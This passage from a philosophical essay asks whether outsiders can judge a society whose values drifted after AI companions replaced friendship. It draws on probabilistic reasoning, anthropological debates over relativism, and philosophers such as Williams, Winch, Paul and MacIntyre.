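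The insiders approve nine times in ten whether or not a loss occurred, so their approval is not evidence either way. The outsider in the second row condemns half of all harmless changes, but her condemnation still raises the probability of a loss to 0.62. A second condemnation from an equally reliable, independent outsider multiplies the odds by 1.6 again and raises the probability to 0.72, and seven in total would raise it above 0.95. If the second outsider had only repeated what the first told her, the probability would stay at 0.62.

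This outsider's approval would be stronger evidence than her disapproval. A verdict of "no loss" lowers the probability of loss from 0.50 to 0.29, while a verdict of "loss" raises it only to 0.62. Her approval changes the probability more because she often condemns. Similarly, if a strict religious community found the AI companions harmless, that would deserve more attention than its disapproval.

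All of this assumes there is a fact about whether the country lost something, which some relativists deny. If there is such a fact, an outsider's verdict is evidence of it provided the outsider is independent of the change and can tell good changes from bad ones.

Exposure makes outsiders less independent, but it weakens some verdicts more than others. Suppose half the outsiders have absorbed the new values from the same feeds and now answer as insiders do, and researchers cannot tell which half. A "loss" verdict from a randomly chosen member of the group then has a probability of 0.45 if there was a loss (the average of 0.80 and 0.10) and 0.30 if there was not. The ratio is 1.5, nearly as good as before. But a "no loss" verdict now has a ratio of 0.79 and lowers the probability of a loss only to 0.44, compared with 0.29 before. So a partly exposed community's criticism can still be useful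 when its approval has lost most of its value. This holds only if exposure makes people more approving. If exposure mainly alarms them, their criticism would lose more of its value than their approval.

It also matters whether the judges reached their verdicts independently, as Sen's favourite example shows. According to a 2010 review of his book *The Idea of Justice* in *Ethics & International Affairs*, he thinks the United States Supreme Court denies itself relevant information when it ignores arguments against the death penalty from European and Latin American courts. But the European countries without the death penalty did not all reach that verdict independently, because abolition has been a condition of joining the Council of Europe since the 1990s. Venezuela abolished the death penalty in 1863, so its verdict adds more evidence than that of another recent Council member would.

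Judges who are fully independent may still be unable to tell good changes from bad. Smith reports a remark by the French Jesuit Claude Buffier about Europeans who were astonished that some North American peoples pressed their children's heads into a square shape. These Europeans forgot that European women had spent nearly a century squeezing their own bodies out of shape. Their verdict seems to have come mostly from unfamiliarity. Smith's own judgment was no more reliable when he depended on hearsay. In the chapter where he carefully distinguishes the starving parent from the prosperous one, he also repeats the claim that "savage" peoples on three continents are practised at hiding the truth.

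Before asking about the change they care about, researchers could test whether outsiders call every change a loss. They would describe other changes to the outsiders, with names and places disguised, choosing only cases on which the society's old and new values agree. Under both sets of values in the friendless country, a fall in drunk driving might be a gain and a rise in the neglect of small children a loss. If an outsider calls both of them losses because both involve strangers doing something new, that outsider's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Passing the test would show only that an outsider can approve of a change, not that they judge friendship well, because the old and new values disagree about friendship.

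### The outsider and the ancestor

A less-exposed community has values of its own and is not a living record of what the exposed society used to be. The exposed society's grandparents judge its new values (V1) by its old ones (V0), so their verdict is predictable whether or not the change was a loss, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An outsider judges V1 by a third set of values, which could rank V1 above or below V0, so the outsider's verdict is worth asking for.

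It also means that an outsider's low opinion of the country today is not enough for a loss verdict. A devout farming community might rate life in the friendless country at 2 out of 10, and also give 2 to the country as it was thirty years ago, because of the bars, the divorces and the football on Sundays. That community dislikes the country but doesn't think it has got worse. If another community gave it 7 for the past and 2 for the present, that would be a loss verdict. Researchers therefore have to describe both periods and ask for a rating of each. They also have to describe the earlier period from records made at the time, since people who now hold V1 may remember it as more tiresome than it was.

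A comparison group should resemble the exposed society as it used to be, but an outside judge should do more than repeat what that society's ancestors would have said. These requirements conflict because the more closely a community's values resemble V0, the more predictable its verdict becomes. If a village already prizes friendship as much as the country's grandparents did, we could have predicted its disapproval from its values, so the disapproval adds little evidence. The village's having reached those values independently may be some evidence in their favour, but less if it values friends mainly because people without a bank or nursery rely on them for loans and childcare.

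So a good comparison group may be a poor judge. Researchers would learn more by asking people whose answer they can't predict, such as a community where old friendships have often turned into feuds and many members might envy the peace of the friendless country. If even they called the change a loss, nostalgia would not explain their verdict.

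## Does relativism rule out judging another society?

An outsider's judgment that a society has lost something is evidence only if there is a fact about whether it has. Moral relativists deny that any such fact holds for everyone. In their view, a practice is right or wrong only by the standards of some group, so a villager who condemns the friendless country is reporting only how it looks by the village's standards.

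In the seventeenth century, the French philosopher Blaise Pascal mocked a justice that stops at a river, with truth on one side of the Pyrenees and error on the other. Lukes (1974), in *Relativism Cognitive and Moral*, asks whether someone who accepts these words has to believe only that cultures differ remarkably, which hardly anyone disputes, or also has to accept a philosophical doctrine.

### A method, a thesis and a rule

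"Relativism" can mean at least three things beyond the fact that societies differ. The first is a method of fieldwork in which anthropologists suspend judgment until they know what a practice means to the people who follow it. The second is the thesis that moral judgments are true only relative to the standards of some group. The third is a rule of tolerance, that people in one society should not condemn or interfere with the ways of another.

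A person can accept one of these without the others. A missionary may use the method to convert people more effectively. Someone who believes in universal moral truths may be tolerant because interference usually goes badly. A conqueror may accept the thesis about truth and argue that conquest is admirable by his own people's standards.

In Santa Clara University's *Of Headhunters and Soldiers*, the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo, who lived among headhunters in the Philippines, calls himself a cultural relativist but not an ethical one. By cultural relativism he means that it is urgent to learn from other cultures, and that people are not deranged or evil just because they live differently. He also thinks a committed anthropologist would have to criticise the inequalities that settler colonialism created. So he suspends judgment for a time and then judges. An outsider assessing the friendless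 country could do the same, starting with the shy widower and his companion.

### How anthropologists moved from method to tolerance, and back

Franz Boas, who did more than anyone to found cultural anthropology in the United States, wanted to free the discipline from theories that ranked peoples on an evolutionary ladder. Brown (2008), in *Cultural Relativism 2.0*, finds Boas's position on relativism somewhat ambiguous. Robert Lowie, a former student, recalled that Boas constantly preached the need to see "the native from within", which is advice about method. Lowie added that the students soon came to regard moral judgments of aboriginal customs as naive, a view that goes beyond method.

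Another of Boas's students, Melville Herskovits, turned the attitude into a doctrine. He held that people judge from experience and interpret that experience through their enculturation, the process by which a society passes on its values and habits. He concluded that no single system of values could be used to judge all the others. His principle applies to insiders too. The citizens of the friendless country approve of their companions because of values and habits they learned largely from AI systems.

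In 1947, while a United Nations commission was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Herskovits wrote a critical "Statement on Human Rights" in response to a survey by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he wrote in a personal capacity, but the text appeared in the journal *American Anthropologist* and later came to represent something like the association's official position. He argued that "universal" rights encoded European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would end up serving empires. He also argued that scientists had found no way to rank cultures, and that this supported respecting their differences.

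Two American anthropologists, Julian Steward and Homer Barnett, objected in the same journal the following year. Herskovits had allowed that when a government oppressed its citizens or attacked weaker peoples, critics might appeal to the people's underlying cultural values to make them see what it was doing. Steward suspected that this exception was meant to permit condemning Nazi Germany, and thought it ruined the argument. He said anthropologists could either tolerate everything or fight intolerance and conquest in all their forms, but could not oppose only some cases and claim to do so as scientists. Barnett argued that a demand for tolerance is itself a value judgment, which no scientific finding can establish.

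Barnett's point still matters because some scholars still appeal to evidence. Goodale, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, argues that the anthropological data did not support the universality of human rights in 1947 and that later fieldwork has not changed this. Fieldwork can show that many peoples do not recognise a given right, but whether they have it anyway is a different kind of question.

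Herskovits's loophole is also of little use against value drift. It depends on a government acting against its people's values, so that a critic of Hitler could appeal to the decency of ordinary Germans. In the friendless country, the people's own values have changed, so a critic who appealed to those values would find that people consider the companions a blessing.

By 1999 the American Anthropological Association had moved a long way from Herskovits. In its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which the members adopted by vote that year, it accepted a responsibility to "protest and oppose" whenever a society denies its own members or others the opportunity to realise their "capacity for culture". It also recognised a right of peoples to change their way of life, provided they do not diminish that capacity in others. Brown gives much of the credit for the anthropologists' change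 of mind to feminist scholars, who showed that societies Herskovits's generation had treated as morally uniform contained men and women with opposed interests. Meanwhile, governments that violated human rights had started to defend themselves with relativist arguments.

The 1999 declaration allows an anthropologist to say that a society has lost something, but there would be little to protest about in the friendless country, which changed its own way of life and silenced nobody. A country whose people had stopped making songs and stories because machines produced them faster would be a harder case. The American Anthropological Association describes culture as depending on people's cooperative efforts, and a people could lose the ability to make those efforts without anyone denying it to them.

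The American anthropologist Geertz (1984) attacked the critics of relativism in *Distinguished Lecture: Anti Anti-Relativism* without defending relativism itself. He compared his position with that of people who opposed the hunt for communists during the Cold War but had no fondness for the Soviet Union. In his account, relativists worry about provincialism, in which a person's sympathies shrink to what his own society has taught him to accept. Their opponents worry that if all standards are local, everything will come to seem equally significant and therefore insignificant. Geertz found provincialism much more common, and wrote that most people he met, himself included, were "all-too-committed to something or other, usually parochial".

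People who cannot imagine why anyone would object to their country's companions are provincial in Geertz's sense, and his cure was getting to know people who live differently. He wrote that we see other people's lives through lenses we have ground ourselves, and that they "look back on ours through ones of their own". He also said that he had strong views about what is commendable. He disliked the anti-relativists' belief that morality is safe only if someone can place it beyond culture. The case for consulting outsiders does not depend on that belief, since the villager also judges from inside a culture.

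### Why the rule of tolerance cannot rest on relativism

The English philosopher Bernard Williams called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy" and possibly the most absurd view that anyone had advanced in moral philosophy. Williams (1972), in *Interlude: Relativism*, sets out the popular version, which he calls vulgar relativism, in three propositions:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
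2. "Right for a given society" means that the practice helps that society to function.
3. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The relativist's conclusion contradicts his starting point. When he says it is wrong to interfere with another society, he means wrong for anyone, but he has just said that "wrong" has no such meaning. Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. By the relativist's own definition, a British relativist can say only that leaving the Ashanti alone was good for the functioning of British society. That is a much weaker claim than he intended, and it may be false, since empires have often benefited from interfering.

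A relativist cannot derive a rule of tolerance from the fact that societies disagree deeply about morality, because they can also disagree about how to treat people with other morals. Some societies prize tolerance and others prize conversion or conquest, so a relativist who tells them all to be tolerant is taking a side.

Someone could keep the rule by giving up relativism and defending tolerance as a moral principle that holds for everyone. People would then have to weigh tolerance against other principles, which would sometimes matter more. Tolerance would also limit what people do more than what they believe. A villager who must not interfere with the friendless country may still think its people have lost something, and most defenders of tolerance would let her say so when a researcher asks.

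Williams's second complaint, about the word "society", is useful for thinking about value drift. Vulgar relativists say that a society needs its values in order to survive. If they define the society by its values, this is trivially true, because a group that loses those values is no longer the same society. If they mean that the people would die out, it is usually false. Williams remarks that some Welsh nationalists suggest that forgetting Welsh would be literally lethal. The friendless country has ceased to exist by the first definition and survived by the second, but neither answer shows whether it is worse off.

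Williams thought the questions worth asking lie between these extremes. Losing a set of values may leave people alive but uprooted and without hope, or a custom that looks minor may turn out to support much of the society's way of life. These are partly matters of fact, so an outsider who has watched people live with friends and without them may have relevant evidence. But Williams warns that even well-established facts of this kind are not enough to settle the question.

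Williams also doubted that people can suspend their moral reactions when they encounter another society. Hernán Cortés's soldiers were horrified by the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed human beings, and Williams thought it absurd to dismiss this reaction as parochial. It showed that they regarded the Aztecs as men, though their own conduct did not always show this. Some would reply that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico. Williams answered by comparing them to a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody. The burglar is trespassing, but he is not therefore obliged to let the murder happen. A colonial past may take away a critic's right to lecture, but it doesn't make the criticism false.

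### Cultures without walls

In her essay "Trying Out One's New Sword" (1981), another English philosopher, Mary Midgley, criticized a related view, which she called moral isolationism. It holds that outsiders cannot judge a culture because they cannot understand it. How far outsiders can understand a culture is a separate problem, which the philosophers Peter Winch and Charles Taylor also addressed. Midgley's example was the samurai who was said to test a new sword on a passing stranger, because a blade that failed to cut through a man in one stroke would disgrace its owner.

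Midgley asked whether the barrier to judging another society works in both directions. She recalled an anthropologist's story of a South American Indian who spent about two weeks in a Brazilian town for an operation and criticised life there harshly when he returned home. The anthropologist called his remarks a damning indictment of Western civilisation. Midgley allowed that the remarks might have been justified, but wondered whether two weeks was enough for him to deliver such an indictment.

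The classical relativists were one-sided in the same way. As Brown reports, they tended to criticise Western industrial societies in terms they would not let anyone use about other peoples. Herskovits's excuse was that the West had far more power to impose its prejudices. That is a reason for Westerners to be careful, but it does not explain why judgments between societies would be legitimate in only one direction. Anyone who wants less-exposed communities to judge an exposed society has to give up isolationism completely, because a ban on judging other societies would apply to those communities too.

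Midgley mainly argued that isolationists would also lose the ability to judge their own society. People learn to judge by comparing, and someone who can't use examples from elsewhere has little to compare with. She also noticed that people who defend the samurai do not really behave like isolationists. They explain the samurai's ideals of discipline and devotion, or say that ordinary Japanese people accepted the risk, which gives a European reasons to weigh.

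Her example was unfortunate, because the shoguns' government outlawed such killings in the seventeenth century and they may never have been an accepted custom. If they weren't, a generation of philosophy students has treated as Japanese culture a practice that the Japanese authorities regarded as murder, and has debated whether to respect it.

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that all cultures have vague boundaries, borrow from one another, and contain people who argue about what their own traditions require. She thought relativists were wrong to picture each culture as self-contained, with one agreed set of standards. The phrase "right by the standards of Japan" may therefore not refer to anything definite. Moody-Adams also doubted that upbringing makes people unable to see what is wrong with their customs. She thought they often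 avoid finding out, which she called affected ignorance.

If she is right, the citizens of the friendless country may know more about their loss than their survey answers suggest. Some may have noticed that they dread retirement, for example, and decided not to think about why. An outsider's question could then remind them of something they half know. However, affected ignorance becomes a less likely explanation as the change recedes into the past, because people who have never had a close friend can't be avoiding the memory of one.

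Brown would reduce relativism to a rule of thumb that keeps anthropologists attentive to views that challenge accepted truths. In that form, relativism is a reason to listen more carefully to a less-exposed community's judgment of another society, but it doesn't exempt any society from that judgment.

### Relativists who avoid the contradiction

None of these arguments refutes the claim that moral truth is relative. That claim becomes contradictory only when combined with a universal ban on judging other societies, and several philosophers have defended versions without the ban.

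The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) that morality arises from implicit agreements among people about how to behave. His relativism at that time covered only what he called inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought to have acted differently. A speaker who makes an inner judgment appeals to motives that he assumes the person shares. Harman therefore found it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, which would imply that Hitler had overlooked a consideration he accepted, but he had no objection to calling Hitler evil.

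In Harman's early view, an inner judgment, such as the claim that someone ought to have acted differently, assumes that the person judged has the relevant motive. If the villager tells a citizen that he ought to have kept his friends, she assumes that he still cares about friendship, and after thirty years he may not. She can say that life in his country has become worse without assuming this. Harman's early view would therefore require her to drop the "ought", but she could still judge that the society has suffered a loss.

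Harman later went further in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), written with Judith Jarvis Thomson, who disagreed with him. He compared moral wrongness to motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and physicists recognise no privileged frame of reference that settles whether she is really moving. Harman thought that an act is likewise right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, and that no framework is the true one. If so, the villager's verdict is true in her framework and false in the citizen's, and no further fact settles which of them is right.

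David Wong, another American philosopher, defends a position in between. In *Natural Moralities* (2006) he argues that more than one morality is true, but many are false. A morality has to enable people to cooperate despite conflicting interests and help each person lead a worthwhile life, and human nature limits the ways of doing this. Wong also requires that people's reasons for accepting a morality not depend crucially on falsehoods. Within these limits, one society may give more weight to community and another to individual freedom, and no one can show by argument that either is mistaken.

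Under Wong's view, if the friendless country's citizens are content only because they falsely believe that their companions love them, the new values fail his test because they rest on that belief, whoever applies the test. If the citizens know exactly what a companion is and simply prefer the quiet, theirs may be one of the true moralities. An outsider could still supply evidence on whether the country has gone outside the limits, for example by noticing that its children no longer learn to settle a quarrel. But if the old and new values both lie within the limits, there is no fact about which is better overall.

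### Before or after?

A society whose values have changed has had two sets of standards, the old values (V0) and the new (V1). Relativists usually speak as though a society had only one set, so in this case they have to say which of them apply. The table lists the possible answers and includes the abolition of slavery as a second case.

| Which standards decide | Giving up friendship | Abolishing slavery | Consequence |
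|---|---|---|---|
| The present ones (V1) | Gain | Gain | Nearly every completed change is an improvement |
| The earlier ones (V0) | Loss | Loss, by the slaveholders' standards | A society can hardly ever improve its values |
| Each set, with neither privileged | Loss by V0, gain by V1 | Loss by V0, gain by V1 | No verdict outranks the others |

If the present standards decide, the answer will also change on a particular day. Suppose that the share of citizens who prefer companions to friends rises steadily from 10 percent to 90 percent over thirty years, and that a society's standards are those of its majority. A woman who complains in the tenth year that the country is going downhill is correct, but the same complaint is mistaken in the twentieth year because the majority view changed in the fifteenth. Reformers, likewise, are wrong until the majority agrees with them.

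Judging the change by the earlier standards is no better, and it's unclear how much earlier those standards should be. The grandparents' values were once new too, and their own grandparents may have thought them frivolous.

A consistent relativist will therefore say only that the change was a loss by V0 and a gain by V1. This takes away the authority of both the outsider and the majority. The outsider's verdict shows only that the change was a loss by her village's standards. The majority's approval shows only that it was a gain by V1, which nobody doubted, so it cannot overrule the grandparents or the outsider.

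The citizens will probably answer that their standards should count because they are the ones who live there. This may be a good principle, but it is not a relativist one, because they expect the villager to accept it whatever the standards of her village. It also concerns who has the right to decide, and people with that right can still misjudge the results of their decisions. A society that uses relativism against its foreign critics also can no longer claim that its own values have improved, whether about friendship or about slavery. It can say only that it now prefers the values it has.

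### When the old values are no longer an option

Williams thought there was some truth in relativism, and in the 1970s and 1980s he tried to isolate it as the "relativism of distance". Porto Macedo (2020) collects the definitions in *Is Bernard Williams' Distance Relativism Really Defeated by Heidi Hurd's Attack on Perspectivalism?* An outlook is a "real option" for a group if the group already holds it, or could adopt it and live by it in its actual historical circumstances without losing its hold on reality or deceiving itself extensively. In his first version, Williams added that the group must be able to justify the move rationally.

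A real confrontation between two outlooks occurs when both are real options for some group. In a notional confrontation, people know about both outlooks, but at least one is not a real option. Williams's example was the life of a Teutonic Knight, which was no longer a real option in 1930s Nuremberg. He held that in a notional confrontation it is out of place to call the other outlook as a whole good or bad, right or wrong, because the judgment has too little to do with any choice the judge could face. He thought justice might be an exception, since past ideas of justice still have a claim on modern people.

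The American legal philosopher Heidi Hurd objected that this would let people judge only ways of life they might adopt, and would prevent them from condemning the practices that outrage them most. Porto Macedo replies that Hurd assumes morality is a system of universal obligations, a conception Williams rejected. That may be so, but the reply would not satisfy anyone who wants to condemn such practices.

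Williams's later restriction of his relativism does more to meet the objection. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he applied the suspension of judgment only to past societies, not to distant living ones, because in the modern world all confrontations between living cultures are real. The philosopher Miranda Fricker welcomes this restriction in her lecture *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), but finds that it doesn't fit his definition of a real confrontation, since there are living cultures that outsiders could never join and may still judge. She proposes drawing the boundary by whether people can have a conversation with the other side, real or imagined, that helps them decide how to live. With living people, she argues, that conversation is already under way. She connects this to the view she attributes to Williams in *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom* (2020),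 that universal rationality leaves much undecided about how to live.

In the friendless country, returning to V0 may become impossible. A citizen could not go back to the old life alone, because he would need other people who knew how to be friends, had their evenings free and didn't mind owing favours. After thirty years there are still enough old people to make a return possible, but after a hundred and fifty, an attempt might be as much of a performance as knighthood in Nuremberg.

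The confrontation with V0 would then be notional, and the citizens could no longer properly call their ancestors' outlook worse than their own. Neither their belief that they have progressed nor their ancestors' complaint would still apply. If Williams was right about justice, the citizens might still say that the old life was unjust to the shy and the housebound. Under Fricker's test, they could judge V0 for longer, since people can argue with the dead through letters and novels if somebody still reads them.

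A less-exposed community can keep the confrontation between two outlooks real, because Williams's definition requires only that both be real options for some group. Suppose people in a village have friendships much like those the country's grandparents had, and their teenagers have begun to ask for companions. The villagers have to choose between something close to V0 and something close to V1, even if people in the capital no longer can. They have every reason to ask which is better, and nothing in Williams's relativism prevents them from answering. They could also make the old values an option for the country again, because a citizen who had never kept a friend could go to the village and learn how.

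The match is imperfect because the village's outlook is not V0. When the villagers judge the country as it is now, they judge a living culture, so Williams's limits do not apply. When they say that it has become worse, they also judge its past, which they know only through its resemblance to their own life. This works only if the resemblance is fairly close, but a closer resemblance also makes their verdict more predictable. Peoples in voluntary isolation, who have even less contact with the country, may be the one living exception to Williams's claim about the modern world, since V1 is not an option for them and nobody can have the conversation with them that Fricker has in mind.

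### What an undecided reader should do with a loss verdict

Only Harman's later relativism rules out every verdict of loss, and it rules out every verdict of gain too. Wong's relativism rules out a verdict of loss when the old and new values are both adequate moralities. The relativism of distance rules it out when the old values are no longer a real option for anyone. The fieldwork method and Geertz's warning about provincialism call for caution, which in practice means hearing the widower out before judging. The rule of tolerance and Harman's early view allow the verdict but restrict what outsiders may do about it or how they may put it to the people concerned.

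Few readers will be certain whether Harman's later view is correct, but they can use an outsider's verdict without settling the matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that there is no fact about whether the country lost anything, a 35 percent chance that there was a loss, and a 35 percent chance that there was none. The outsider from the earlier example then tells her there was a loss. This outsider says "loss" 80 times in 100 when there was a loss and 50 times in 100 when there was none. The outsider will still give a verdict if there is no fact, and the reader might guess that it would be "loss" 65 times in 100, midway between the other two figures.

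With these numbers, the probability of a loss rises from 35 to 43 percent, the probability of no loss falls from 35 to 27 percent, and the probability that there is no fact of the matter stays at 30 percent. The odds of a loss against no loss rise by a factor of 1.6, the same as they would for a reader who had never considered relativism.

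## Can outsiders understand a change they have not lived through?

The outsider in that calculation says "loss" more often after a real loss than after a harmless change. She can do so only if she understands what she is judging, and the people she judges will often tell her that she doesn't. Suppose a researcher asks a villager who has never used an AI companion what she thinks of a widower in the friendless country who loves his. She says he has settled for very little, and he replies that she doesn't know what she is talking about.

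He may be right. If the villager lives with a companion for a year, she will learn what he means, but by then she may love hers too, and her approval would be no better as evidence than his. The exposure that lets a judge understand the change also takes away her independence.

### What looks pointless from outside

Outsiders often mistake a practice for a bad version of something they do themselves. *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*, the Spanish translation of a 1964 essay by the British philosopher Peter Winch, argues this using the example of the Azande of central Africa. The Azande blamed many misfortunes on witchcraft and used an oracle to find the witch. An operator gave a chicken a substance called *benge* and asked a yes-or-no question, and the bird's death or survival was the answer. The test was then repeated on a second bird, with the meanings of death and survival reversed.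 If the two answers conflicted, the Azande might conclude that the *benge* was bad or that the operator had broken a taboo.

In *Witchcraft* (1935), the English anthropologist Evans-Pritchard drew on twenty months among the Azande, whose beliefs he thought false but coherent on the whole. He also noticed an apparent contradiction. The Azande held that men inherited witchcraft through the male line and that a post-mortem could reveal it. One positive result should therefore make all the men of a clan witches, and one negative result should clear them all, so after enough post-mortems every man would count as both a witch and not a witch. The Azande saw the point of this argument but did not accept its conclusion.

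Winch thought the misunderstanding was on the European side. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes Winch's complaint about the European "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go". The Azande consulted the oracle to decide what to do, not to test a theory, and Winch suggested that their rites gave them ways of living with resentment, illness and bad luck. An outsider who sees the rites only as a failed technique misses their purpose.

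The villager could make the same mistake. She asks whether the companion really remembers the widower's wife, learns that it looks up stored text, and concludes that he is a fool. But he may already know that. Winch discusses a report of Aboriginal people who carried a stick or stone that they treated as the owner's soul, and who anointed themselves as they would anoint the dead if they lost it. He compares them to a lover who loses a lock of his beloved's hair and asks her to forgive him. Nobody thinks this man has false beliefs about hair. The widower's evening conversations may be more like keeping the lock of hair than like a mistake about software.

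Winch's argument defends a practice better against the charge that it is pointless than against the charge that it does harm. A chicken's death could still lead people to blame an illness on a neighbour who had nothing to do with it. Winch accepted that people can make mistakes in magic, as they can in science. Jarvie, a philosopher who replied to him, thought Winch still conceded too much to relativism, because people in every culture judge other cultures and may legitimately do so.

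Winch also argued that every society has to deal with birth, death and relations between the sexes, so an outsider puzzled by a custom can start by asking how it bears on these. For example, a villager who has buried her husband already knows something about why a widower might want to talk to someone or something that remembers his wife.

Living among the Azande during his fieldwork taught Evans-Pritchard to reason about witchcraft as they did, and he wrote that he had trouble freeing himself from Zande "unreason". But he did free himself, and he went on thinking they were wrong, so understanding a way of life doesn't always make a judge accept it.

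### Words and feelings that come with taking part

Some judgments require concepts that an outsider may lack. Words such as "tactful" and "cruel" describe and evaluate at once, and philosophers call the concepts behind them thick. The philosopher John McDowell argued that someone with no feeling for the concerns behind such a concept could not work out how to apply it to new cases. Suppose companion users call an evening "unowed" when they have enjoyed someone's full attention and nobody expects anything in return. An outsider thinks the word means "selfish". After they correct her, she applies it to a night alone with the radio, which is also wrong because the radio can't give her attention.

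Bernard Williams thought that a sympathetic observer could learn to predict how people use such a word without coming to share their values. If so, the villager can learn to do this too, but she will need time and patient teachers.

The citizens have the same handicap in judging the way of life their country gave up. Few people under forty in the friendless country have ever stood by a friend who was behaving badly, and they would probably use "loyal" about as well as the villager uses "unowed". If nobody can judge a way of life without having lived it, most of the country cannot judge friendship or say that giving it up was a gain.

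The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a kind of ignorance that is harder to overcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains her idea that some experiences change people in two ways. They teach people what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and they change what people want and care about. Her standard example is becoming a parent. Paul (2019) also imagines an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. A person may know as much about vampires as any human can and still not know what it is like to be one.

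Other people's reports do not fill this gap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of durian, a fruit that some people love and others say smells of dead rats. Someone who has heard both descriptions still doesn't know how it will taste to her or whether she will like it. The villager may likewise read a hundred accounts by companion users without knowing what the widower feels when his companion asks about his day. If she starts using a companion to find out, she may come to want different things.

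The change may also happen too gradually for her to notice. The Stanford entry describes love this way. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the first dinner transforms anyone, but decades later each partner has become someone their younger self could not have imagined. The widower, likewise, may have begun by asking his companion for a soup recipe.

Many philosophers think Paul overstates the difficulty. According to the Stanford entry, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. The villager might have kept a diary, prayed every night or loved a dog, and each of these has something in common with talking to a companion. Paul replies that if the earlier experience was similar enough, the person had already undergone the transformation. That reply may save her definition, but it also implies that a villager with similar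 enough experience could understand companions without having used one.

Amy Kind thinks people can gradually imagine their way from experiences they have had to ones they have not, such as from babysitting to parenthood. In *Familiar transformative experiences*, Randell lists several philosophers who agree that people can imagine transformative experiences, but points out that this makes it unclear what the experience itself teaches. Nomy Arpaly attributes much of the difficulty to poor imagination and overconfidence. For example, a depressed person's relatives may refuse to believe what he tells them because they are sure they know what sadness is. Arpaly's diagnosis suggests that the villager should believe the widower when he says he is no longer lonely, even if she cannot imagine how a machine could help.

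Paul's problem is also mainly about people choosing for themselves. To decide whether to get a companion, the villager would need to know how she would take to one, and she may not be able to learn that from the average user's experience. Reports from many users are much more useful for judging what companions have done to a country, because that depends on how its people generally fare. But if the users' values have changed, she will learn from their reports how they feel now and perhaps little about what they have lost.

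### Describing both ways of life

An outsider describing the change doesn't have to choose between her own words and the widower's. Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, proposed a "language of perspicuous contrast" in *Understanding and ethnocentricity*, the text of a lecture he gave in Delhi in 1981. NAU's *Questions & Answers #4*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, quotes his description of a language that presents both ways of life "as alternative possibilities in relation to some human constants at work in both". An outsider using that language has to make sense of what people are doing from their own point of view, but she doesn't have to accept everything they say about themselves.

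The villager describes the widower as having a gadget instead of friends, while he describes what she calls affection as a set of debts. A language of contrast might start from the fact that people in both places get lonely and want somebody to know them. The difference would then be that the village meets this need with attention people have to return, while the country meets it with attention they don't have to return.

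The villager and the widower could both learn from this description. She may notice that some of her friends visit mainly because she once lent them money, and he may notice that nobody has needed him for years. Taylor wanted both sides to learn about themselves in this way, and thought that understanding another society ought to "alter our self-understanding".

However, the wording of the description may depend on who writes it. Researchers from the friendless country may write "attention without obligation", which makes the companion sound appealing, while a village priest might write "attention that takes no sacrifice". *Comparativists and cosmopolitans on cross cultural conversations* objects that Taylor, despite his emphasis on conversation, portrays the people being interpreted more as passive subjects than as agents. A fairer procedure would let the villager and the widower each correct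 the draft until both recognised themselves in it, though they might still disagree about which life is better.

In their dispute over the Azande, Winch accused the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre of seeing Azande magic as nothing but a failed way of growing crops. MacIntyre later demanded much more of anyone trying to understand a foreign tradition. Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us* quotes his 1988 statement that this means trying to give "the kind of account which an adherent would give". He thought people should learn the other tradition as a "second first language", as a child would, by living in it instead of translating from their own. In his view, only someone who speaks both languages can tell what will not translate.

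MacIntyre also explained how one tradition could prove better than another without a neutral judge. People in a tradition sometimes run into problems that they cannot solve by its standards. If a rival tradition provides solutions, and an explanation of why their own could not, they can see for themselves a reason to switch. As *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) puts it, conversion can then be a movement towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

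Suppose the friendless country values calm above almost everything, and after thirty years its people become restless. The companies make their companions more attentive, which makes the restlessness worse. A villager suggests that people also need others to depend on them, and that a companion that never asks for help cannot meet this need. If her explanation fits the facts better than any the citizens have, her verdict counts by their own standards. The citizens could offer the village the same kind of insight if their country had solved a bullying problem that the village still had.

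MacIntyre's method depends on a crisis, though, and value drift may prevent one. If the citizens stop caring about what they have lost, they will not experience its absence as a problem, and the villager may have no crisis to explain to them.

Outsiders can judge many losses without learning anything as demanding as a second language, because the effects are visible to anyone. The villager can find out who drives people home after an operation, how long people who die alone go undiscovered, and how many people give a kidney to someone outside their family. A drinker's daughter doesn't need to get drunk to know what alcohol has done to her father. But the villager must also count the visible gains, such as a widower who has started eating properly again. She also has to decide how much a missing lift home matters, since some people would be fine with a taxi.

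### Why not ask those who have tried both?

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed a rule that seems to settle such disputes. One pleasure is better in quality than another if people "competently acquainted with both" strongly prefer it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He applied the rule to ways of living as well as single pleasures. Under this rule, neither the villager, who has never had a companion, nor a citizen who has never had a close friend could decide.

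Mill's rule assumes that judges can still appreciate both options. A person who tries two soups on the same evening can compare them because the second soup doesn't change what he likes. The widower seems to qualify as a judge, since he had friends before he had a companion, and he prefers the companion. But his years with it may have changed what he wants from company, in which case he is comparing his present life with one he no longer has a taste for.

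Experimenters could partly correct for this by varying the order. Half of a group could spend a year with companions and then a year among friends, while the other half does the reverse. If each half prefers whatever it had last, the preference is probably just habit, but if both prefer friends, habit cannot be the whole explanation.

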